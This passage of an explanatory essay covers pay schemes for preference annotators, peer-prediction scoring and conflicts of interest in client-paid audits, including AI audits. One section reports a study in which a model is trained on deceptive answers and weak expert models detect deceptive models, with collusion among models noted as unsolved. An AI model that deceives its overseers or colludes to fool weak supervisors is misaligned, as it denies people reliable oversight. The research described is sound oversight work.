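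The judges should be experts with no time limit and full access to sources, since hurried judges might reward the shortcuts the experiment is meant to detect. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% would take about 4,900 comparisons for each pair of models, and more if results varied much between training runs. The developer should also use tasks a computer can check, and separately measure length, confidence and agreement with mistaken users.

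Repeating every run with four times as many labels would help separate the explanations. If most errors are random, the model trained on minimally checked labels should do about as well as the others, or catch up as the data grows. If shared shortcuts cause most of the harm, that model should stay behind however many labels it gets, and the repairs should recover only part of the difference. If strict checks make no difference at either dataset size, the developer would do better to spend the money on harder prompts or better-qualified annotators.

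## Whether payment rules can buy careful and honest judgement

A developer that wants fewer careless labels can raise the rate, offer a bonus for good work, or make each annotator's pay depend on what other annotators said. In the principal-agent model, annotators respond to such offers. Experiments on crowdsourcing platforms show that they do, but only on some tasks, and a badly chosen payment rule can make the work worse.

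### Higher rates and bigger bonuses

Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a fixed amount per task and let them do as many as they liked. Higher rates led people to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) find this unsurprising in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, because someone who earns the same for every acceptable answer gains more by moving on to the next task than by improving an answer. The better-paid workers also named a higher sum when asked what the task was worth, so the extra money may not have felt generous.

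Yin and colleagues paid for results instead. Each person did two short tasks of the same kind, either clicking a button that kept moving or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for making more than 400 clicks in three minutes or finding all five differences. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on the results.

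Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. People whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 49 clicks more than people who stayed at 4 cents. On the picture task, people whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found 0.6 fewer differences the second time than people who had been on 4 cents throughout. Workers apparently judge a payment against the previous one. If the same is true of annotators, a vendor that cuts its rates halfway through a project may get worse work than one that paid the low rate from the start. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary workforce, because Yin and colleagues excluded the roughly one in five workers who couldn't say afterwards whether their bonus had changed.

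Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes in a difficult real-world task, and found that payment could make the work faster but lower its quality.

### When a bonus improves the work

All of Yin and colleagues' workers could earn a bonus, so the experiment couldn't show whether offering one helped. Ho, Suri and colleagues included workers who weren't offered one in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some got the extra $1 unconditionally, and the rest got no bonus.

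Both bonuses led people to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. Because fewer than half of the workers earned the conditional bonus, it cost about 36 cents per extra mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional one.

The unconditional bonus helped, which it shouldn't have done if workers cared only about money they could lose. Ho and colleagues think the workers believed they could lose it, because customers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and a worker whose work is rejected loses the payment and gets a lower approval rating. To test this, the researchers promised half of the workers the base payment if they found just one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

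This result is awkward for labour groups that want vendors to guarantee pay, but workers may have taken the promise to pay for one mistake to mean that finding one was enough. In a follow-up experiment, some workers could earn the bonus by finding 5 mistakes, and others by finding 25% of those that other workers found. There were 20 planted mistakes, so the percentage target could never be more than 5, but workers didn't know that, and those given the percentage found 1.9 more mistakes. A vendor might therefore be able to guarantee basic pay without losing quality if it also offered a bonus with a demanding target. The first experiment is consistent with this, because the promise made no significant difference among workers who could earn the conditional bonus.

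The size of the bonus mattered up to a point. A 5-cent bonus did little, and on average each extra dollar led workers to find 1.4 more mistakes. This helps explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), who offered bonuses of 3 cents on a base of 30, found that most of the 14 incentive schemes they compared made little difference. It also fits Yin and colleagues' result, since their smallest bonus was four times the base pay. The bonus worked when the target was anywhere from 25% to 75% of the mistakes others found, but requiring 100% didn't clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up.

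Ho and colleagues then tried bonuses on other tasks:

| Task | Workers | Effect of the bonus | Results of people who took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | 1.3 more found out of 20 | 0.42 more found per extra minute |
| Saying whether two images are identical | 800 invited | More correct answers than with any flat payment | 0.17 more correct per extra minute |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear effect | No clear difference |
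| Transcribing strongly accented speech | 400 | No clear effect | No clear difference |

The workers who copied handwriting without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed speech got only 75.4% right, but trying harder apparently didn't help them understand the accents. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus works only where extra effort produces better work. They suggest that customers first run a small pilot at a flat rate and check whether people who take longer do better work. This check wouldn't be conclusive, because slower workers may differ from faster ones in other ways.

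Preference labelling probably includes some tasks where extra effort improves accuracy and some where it doesn't. A bonus could get raters to check a factual claim more carefully, but extra effort won't help them choose between two equally good poems. Time limits can also make a bonus useless. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, raters earned more for correct judgements but had too little time to read the passages.

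These bonus experiments are also more than a decade old. A chatbot can now find 20 spelling mistakes in seconds, so a bonus for finding them would reward people who use one. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the participants who submitted text they couldn't have typed scored higher than the others, so a bonus based on those scores would have gone disproportionately to them.

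### Questions with known answers

Golden questions let a company pay for accuracy on preference labels without experts redoing the work. Liu and colleagues set two criteria for choosing them. The answer must be close to certain, because a careful person and a guesser will do equally well on a question that splits opinion evenly. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators could take care only when they know they are being tested. Even so, workers can learn to recognise such questions.

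Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find suitable questions. If the model gives answer A a probability *p* of being preferred, the certainty of the pair is 2 × |*p* − ½|, which is 0 when *p* is ½ and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. The company takes the pairs with the highest certainty and can have experts check them. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tried, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded label for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

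A reward model's certainty can come from a bias, though. If the model has learned to score long answers higher, some of its most certain pairs will be those where one answer is much longer. A company that based bonuses on those pairs would be paying annotators to prefer longer answers too. The expert check is therefore more important than its place as an optional last step suggests.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers nine times, and two of the nine were golden questions. Half of the people saw golden questions that looked like the other seven, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right.

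| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of question separated better annotators from worse ones, and the ordinary-looking questions did so by a wider margin. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 people in each half, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the ordinary-looking questions had a stronger influence on how people behaved. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it can't show this, or whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It does show that golden questions can help detect careless annotators.

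Two golden questions are also too few to base pay on. In Liu and colleagues' model of effort, an annotator at half effort still picks the better answer 95% of the time when it is much better than the other, and so would pass both questions 91% of the time. With 50 such questions, that annotator would get them all right only 9% of the time, compared with 88% for a fully careful annotator. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. So many are needed because golden questions must have certain answers, and a half-hearted annotator usually gets the clearest questions right.

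### Rewards for questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, shows how a reward can attract flawed questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions and sent human reviewers only those that several leading models had failed. This filter could also let through questions whose official answer was wrong, because a model that answered correctly would be marked as failing.

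Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and a question reaches the reviewers only if the models' answers don't match its key. The models fail 10% of the 950 sound questions, so 95 of those get through. They disagree with the wrong key on 95% of the other 50, so about 48 of those get through too. A third of the questions that reach the reviewers then have a wrong key, up from 5% of submissions. If better models failed only 5% of the sound questions, the share would rise to half. The filter therefore becomes less reliable as models improve, even if the experts are just as careful.

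Human reviewers should catch these errors, but they didn't have to verify an author's reasoning in full if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology questions with the scientific literature. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The exam's makers replied with their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. Some of the disputed answers may be defensible, since experts also disagree about questions whose official answers are correct. The makers later issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond.

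Even an 18% error rate would be high for an answer key, and it could arise without misconduct. An author who made an honest mistake had a better chance of a prize than one who wrote a sound question of ordinary difficulty. The same incentive applies to annotators who write "stumpers". On the Outlier project that paid only if the model failed, a worker who was nearly out of time could earn the fee by marking a correct answer wrong. A vendor could remove this incentive by paying only after a second expert had reached the same answer without seeing the key.

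### Paying for agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, a company can compare an annotator's label with a colleague's. The simplest rule pays both annotators whenever their labels match. If honest annotators agree on 70% of pairs, they earn 70% of the maximum. If they all choose the first answer every time, they earn the maximum without reading anything.

Paying annotators for agreement can also punish honesty even when everyone else is honest. Suppose an annotator spots a subtle harm in a chatbot's answer and knows that a careful colleague would notice it only 40% of the time. Reporting "harmful" has a 40% chance of matching the colleague's report, while reporting "safe" has a 60% chance. The annotator therefore earns less on average by reporting a problem the company wants to know about.

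Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to avoid this. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction that Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe in terms of a bonus question and a penalty question. The annotator gains a point for matching a colleague on the bonus question, *j*. They lose a point if their answer to *j* matches the colleague's answer to an unrelated question, *k*:

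$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[a_j = b_j] - \mathbf{1}[a_j = b_k]$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two people's answers, and each bracket equals 1 if the answers in it match and 0 if they don't. The match rate on unrelated questions shows how often two people would agree without looking at the content. Honest annotators who match on 70% of shared pairs and choose the first answer half the time will match on 50% of unrelated pairs, so they score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Annotators who always choose the first answer match on every pair of both kinds, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

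The correction also fixes the safety example. Reporting "harmful" now has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, because only 10% of the colleague's other labels are "harmful". Reporting "safe" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

For two-way choices, theorists have proved that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, provided that honest answers to the same question tend to match. In other words, an annotator whose colleagues are all honest can't raise their expected score by lying. The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria, and some of them pay better:

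| What both annotators do | Match on the same pair | Match on unrelated pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Submit verdicts from the same chatbot | 94% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The chatbot figure assumes that the model repeats its verdict as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, and that it favours neither position. The correction removes agreement unrelated to the content, but it doesn't separate careful judgement from a shortcut that depends on the content, such as judging by length. Annotators can produce the results in the last two rows without conspiring if they all take the same shortcut.

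The problem is worse when careful reading takes effort. If honest people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, someone who always chooses it without reading scores 0.1 against an honest colleague, half what an honest annotator would score. Suppose reading a pair properly takes $1 worth of the annotator's time. To make reading worthwhile, the company has to pay at least $10 a point, because reading adds only 0.1 to the score. At that rate an honest annotator earns $2 a pair on average, but two annotators who both always choose the longer answer earn $5 each. The company could reduce this incentive by scoring people only on pairs whose answers are similar in length, but it would have to know about each shortcut in advance.

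### Bonuses with a pass mark

The proof for Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule concerns the average score, but many companies pay a bonus above a pass mark or dismiss the lowest scorers. Zhang and colleagues show that honesty may not be an annotator's best strategy under such rules. In their example, two annotators answer the same two questions, and each question serves once as the bonus question and once as the penalty question. An annotator gets the lowest possible score, −1, only by giving different answers to the two questions and disagreeing with the other annotator on both. With the 70% agreement rate used above, this happens to an honest annotator 4.5% of the time. Someone who always chooses the first answer never scores −1, and so would be safer than an honest annotator if the company dismissed everyone with that score.

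Zhang and colleagues therefore want a stronger guarantee, which they call stochastically dominant truthfulness. Whatever pass mark a company chooses, an honest annotator must be at least as likely to reach it as a dishonest one, assuming the annotator's colleague is honest. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score, however the company converts scores into pay.

One way to get this guarantee is to turn each score into a chance of winning a lottery. The company groups the questions into separate bonus-and-penalty pairs and rescales each score so that −1 becomes a 0% chance of winning a point and 1 becomes a 100% chance. The annotator's final score is the share of lotteries won. A dishonest annotator can only change the chance of winning each lottery, and honesty already makes that chance as high as possible.

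The lotteries add a lot of luck. Suppose a company wants to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on half of the items, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. It needs about 240 shared items under the original rule, which compares every bonus question with all the others, and about 2,100 with lotteries.

Zhang and colleagues' own rule, enforced agreement, avoids most of this cost. The company decides in advance how many times each answer should appear, for example 50 "first" and 50 "second" in 100 pairs. If an annotator chooses "first" 60 times, the software picks ten of those at random and counts them as "second". The company then pays annotators according to how often their adjusted answers match a colleague's. An annotator who always chooses "first" has half of their answers flipped at random, so they match a colleague about half the time, while an honest annotator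 still matches close to 70% of the time.

They prove that this rule meets the stronger standard when there are two possible answers and honest annotators agree more often than chance, but the rule fails to meet it when there are three or more. NVIDIA's annotators placed each pair on a scale with six positions, so the company would have to reduce their answers to a two-way choice before relying on the proof. Annotators could also still get paid for using a shared shortcut, because two who always choose the longer answer would nearly always match.

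Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in simulations. They took the agreement rate from a real dataset, in which people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise, and simulated 50 annotators who each labelled 50 of 500 items. Enforced agreement with a pass-mark bonus was the cheapest way to get a given level of effort, and its cost advantage grew as the level rose. The simulated annotators responded to incentives exactly as assumed in the theory, so the result is little evidence of how people would react to software that changes some of their answers before paying them.

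### Peer-based pay for people and models

Some simpler peer-based rules have been tested on workers. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 schemes and found that two produced better work, both of which tied pay to other people's answers. One took money away from workers who disagreed with the others, and the other asked workers to predict how their peers would respond.

In theory, a penalty for disagreement is a bad rule, since everyone can avoid it by always choosing the first answer. It may have worked because strangers doing a single short task could not coordinate and assumed that careful work was the best way to match each other's answers. Annotators who spend months on the same project and share a chat room might learn that they can match without working carefully.

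*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tests a more sophisticated rule, the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rare answers, in inverse proportion to how often people give them. In the safety example, a match on "harmful" would pay 10 points and a match on "safe" about 1.1. An annotator who spots a harm then expects 4 points for reporting it and about 0.7 for hiding it. In the experiments, the rule corrected biases that workers shared and raised accuracy by 80% in the best case. This is some of the most direct evidence that peer prediction can change what people report. Whether it would do so for preference labels is an open question, because measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare with.

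Peer prediction may be easier to use on AI models, which a developer can train on the scores directly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, predict another model's answer to the same question:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other answer})$$

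If the expert gives the other answer a probability of 10% before seeing this one and 40% after, this one scores log 4, or about 1.4. An answer that doesn't change that probability scores 0. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and a 135-million-parameter expert model. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test of whether scores could identify deceptive models, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the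 expert was over 100 times smaller than the deceptive model.

The setup favoured the method because only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues assume in their proofs that no group of models deceives together, and they describe collusion as a problem that needs more research. Models can also share errors without colluding, and Stolwijk and colleagues' 20 AI annotators shared many. An answer that contains a common error helps to predict other answers that contain it, so peer prediction would reward that error, just as it rewards two annotators for choosing the longer answer.

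### Annotators who care about the result

The annotators discussed so far want only money and little work. Others may care how the finished model behaves, and a bonus for matching a colleague may not outweigh that. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to make the model suit their own tastes. Unlike the attackers in the poisoning experiments, these people may have reasonable tastes, but they exaggerate them because the training method rewards it.

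Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be, and their honest ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the developer uses the average, it will set formality at 5.2. The person who wants 9 can raise the average to 7.2 by reporting 19. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are open to this kind of manipulation. With one of them, in the worst case, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

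A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best possible model would provide.

The proof treats training as an election. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on voting implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose there are 40 annotators and the rule always follows the first, who values model A at 1 and model B at 0.99. The other 39 value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, with an average value of 0.025, although B's average is almost 1. A rule that can choose only between two fixed options fails when everyone dislikes both.

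These are worst cases, and real annotators rarely disagree so completely. With an extra assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues can do much better by estimating each person's preferences separately and then taking the median for each feature of the answers. In the formality example, the median is 5 whether the last person reports 9 or 19. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

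People can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels from each person. This result also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently. That is often false for chatbots, since a more detailed answer is usually also longer. If features are linked, someone can misreport their preference on one to influence another.

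The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One term in the bound on its error grows in proportion to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of annotators and *n* is the number of labels from each. A developer that goes from 10 annotators to 100 therefore needs 100 times as many labels from each of them to keep that term the same. Most preference datasets instead have many annotators who each supply a small share of the data. NVIDIA, with more than 6,400 annotators, would have far too many to estimate each person's preferences well. It could group people with similar preferences and take the median of the groups, but it would then have to stop people from misreporting their preferences to get into a more influential group.

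## Why an auditor paid by the client may go easy

A developer that pays annotators usually wants accurate labels, even if it can't tell whether it is getting them. A company that pays for an audit of its own AI system may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one. Regulators, customers and investors need the accurate report, but they seldom choose the auditor or pay the fee.

### How a client can influence an audit

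The client picks the auditor, which can bias the result even if nobody lies. If ten auditors honestly differ in how strict they are and the client hires the most lenient, the report will be too favourable. The client also agrees the fee and scope with the auditor, and decides which documents, staff and models the auditor can see. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits, which had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

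The contract may let the client review the report before publication or keep it private. The client also decides afterwards whether to hire the same auditor again. Charities that audit AI for free face a similar pressure, because they need the developer's permission to examine its next model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this may lead these charities to soften their findings.

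An auditor can go easy on a client in several ways:

- **Bribery.** The client pays for a false finding.
- **Softened judgement.** The auditor sees a serious problem and calls it minor, perhaps without noticing the bias.
- **Narrow scope.** The report is accurate but leaves out the riskiest part, such as a more capable model that only the developer's staff use.
- **Silence.** The auditor tells the client about the problem, but a confidentiality agreement prevents them from telling anyone else.

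Bribery and deliberately softening a judgement are misconduct. An auditor who accepts a narrow scope or keeps quiet may be following the contract, but the public can end up just as misinformed.

It seems common for AI auditors not to share their findings publicly. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and only four linked to results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Most of the auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the client never made.

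### When going easy pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and is deciding whether to play it down. The client will drop the auditor with probability *h* after an honest report and *s* after a softened one. Let *V* be the profit the auditor expects from this client in future, *p* the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and *L* the cost of exposure. An auditor who cares only about money softens the report if

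$$(h - s)\,V > p\,L$$

Suppose the client brings in $200,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, so *V* is $1 million. If an honest report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, it costs the auditor $300,000 on average. Being caught softening the report would cost $3 million in fines and lost clients, but the chance of being caught is only 5%, so the expected cost is $150,000. The auditor can therefore expect to make more money by softening the report, as long as the chance of being caught is below 10%.

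If someone else assigns the auditor and the client can't influence future assignments, *h* equals *s*, and the auditor gains no future business by being lenient. Repeating some of the auditor's measurements raises *p* instead. But even an assigned auditor can save money by skipping the work. If proper testing costs $50,000, inventing the results is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 1.7%.

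### The trial in Gujarat

The best test of these remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution. The factories chose and paid these auditors. The rules already limited an auditor to three years in a row at one factory and made filing false reports grounds for decertification.

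The market price suggested that many auditors weren't doing full audits. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

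1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

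The researchers had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other factories near the end of the trial to measure misreporting under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they would look legal without looking too good.

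| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over repeat readings, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop. This also counts against the idea that auditors' ties to clients bias them too much for incentives to matter.

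Six months after the last audit visits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which means many of these factories polluted less but still exceeded the limit. The size of the effect depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

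### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every factory in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. Without repeat readings, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of testing would still have a reason to invent readings.

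Two patterns suggest pay and checks each had some effect. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers hadn't randomized the timing, so something else may also have changed. Auditors whose work had recently been checked were also more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they thought their audits there might be checked too.

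Until 2011, mayors in Italy could choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. A reform then assigned auditors at random, starting in each town when the current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax.

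The improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term. This fits the inequality, since that auditor could still have hoped for reappointment and so had future business to lose. But the reform also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, and in small towns most of the improvement came where one of them took over. Random assignment may have worked partly by changing who did the audits.

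Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse, especially in places with low social capital, where some statistical signs of fraud also became less common. The two studies disagree about what happened to reported surpluses. Stricter auditors could raise them by making towns manage money better, or lower them by stopping towns from making their accounts look better than they were. Neither study had a check like Gujarat's repeat readings to show the true state of a town's finances.

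Governments have since adopted parts of the Gujarat package. Gujarat changed its audit scheme after the trial to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 require random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave payment to guidelines that the central government may issue. If factories can still bargain over the fee, auditors may again charge too little to cover the cost of doing the work.

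### Evidence from ratings, accounts and car inspections

Car emissions testing provides evidence on separate parts of the inequality. Drivers are less likely to return to a station that fails their car, according to research that Raji and colleagues review, so stations lose business by being honest. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed, as the inequality predicts when *V* is larger.

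Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that another agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business.

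In financial auditing, Causholli and colleagues found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor later. The best-known case is Enron, the energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting. However, one study found that selling extra services did not lower the quality of the expert reports that accounting firms wrote for takeover targets.

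Long relationships can also make auditors lenient. In almost 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were easier on sites they had visited before. The evidence on whether forcing clients to change auditors helps is mixed, because a new auditor has to spend time learning how the client works. That could be a serious problem in AI, where an auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems.

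### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of client-paid audits can reply that a report is worth buying only if its readers trust the auditor. A lenient auditor risks losing that trust, being sued and losing its licence. Some evidence supports this. In Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have been able to charge more. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which publicly recognized auditors were more accurate than others, particularly when they had a conflict of interest. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people to name the best AI auditors, everyone named by several respondents had published at least one audit.

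But auditors have a reputation with clients as well as with the people who read their reports, and a factory that wants a clean report will look for an auditor known for leniency. Auditors in Gujarat misreported despite the threat of decertification, since a severe penalty has little effect if nobody checks the work.

An auditor held liable also can't lose more than it has. If the auditor in the earlier example could lose only $1 million, a 5% chance of exposure would have an expected cost of $50,000, far less than the $300,000 at stake in future business. Insurance could cover larger claims, but the insurer would bear much of the cost of a bad audit and would need its own way to check the auditor.

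Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better when a few large firms dominate the market, but they note that even such a market hasn't kept reporting reliable in the US without oversight. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can discipline them. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors subject to the Board's inspections did better work than those it couldn't inspect. Reputation and liability probably deter lax auditing, but mainly when someone is likely to find the auditors' mistakes.

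### What researchers propose for AI

Raji and colleagues want a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also propose an oversight board that could set standards, discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to clients. Auditors would register their reports, and the public or approved readers could see at least a summary, which would make it harder for a client to hide a bad result.

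Many people in the field support compulsory audits and disclosure but are less keen on supervising auditors. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 95% wanted the law to require audits of at least high-stakes systems, and 82% wanted compulsory disclosure of results. Accrediting auditors and creating a central body to oversee AI systems were among the three lowest-ranked of 13 options. Some respondents were auditors, who might not welcome supervision, but they may also fear that rigid rules would reward box-ticking. The paper still recommends a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation. It also recommends including the people most at risk of harm in audits, which could prevent the client from deciding alone which harms count.

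Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on its findings, but that this rule isn't enough while the client controls the auditor's future work. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund, an industry levy or business customers could pay instead, but they don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate report because it pays for harm from dangers the auditor misses, but this applies only to harms its policy covers.

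Gujarat's system would be harder to run in AI, where there are few developers and few qualified auditors. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but an AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend barring lead auditors from holding shares in the client and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

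Central payment also wouldn't help an auditor who needs the developer's goodwill to see its next model. The developer would have to guarantee access in advance, or the law would have to require it. Raji and colleagues consider poor access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. They suggest that auditors could test a model through a controlled connection without receiving a copy, as the US standards agency does with face recognition systems.

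### Whether a second auditor could repeat the work

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 98% of 1,000 harmful requests, a second team can send the model the same requests and count the refusals.

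The second team would have to test the same version of the model with the same settings and safeguards. A developer may change a model within days, so an honest audit could look wrong when repeated. To prevent this, the developer could preserve the version the auditor tested. It would also have to avoid training on the test questions, or the model might do better the second time without being any safer.

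The result of a search for hidden dangers depends partly on how hard the auditor looks. An auditor who spends a day trying to get past a model's safeguards and fails has shown only that one day's effort wasn't enough. If a second team succeeds, the first may have been lazy, less skilled or unlucky. Records of what each team tried would help show which, as would an agreement beforehand on how much effort to make.

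It is even harder to check judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent in a randomized trial, but Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditing still has no detailed, generally accepted criteria to train people on.

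When judgements vary this much, a single disagreement is weak evidence that an auditor is dishonest, but a consistent tilt in the client's favour is stronger evidence. Suppose an honest auditor is the more lenient one in half of all disagreements with a second auditor, and a biased auditor is the more lenient one in 70%. Telling the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, would take about 62 disagreements. If auditors disagree on 40% of judgements, the second auditor would have to repeat about 155 judgements to find that many disagreements. A regulator could collect 155 repeated judgements much more easily across hundreds of factories than from a few AI developers.

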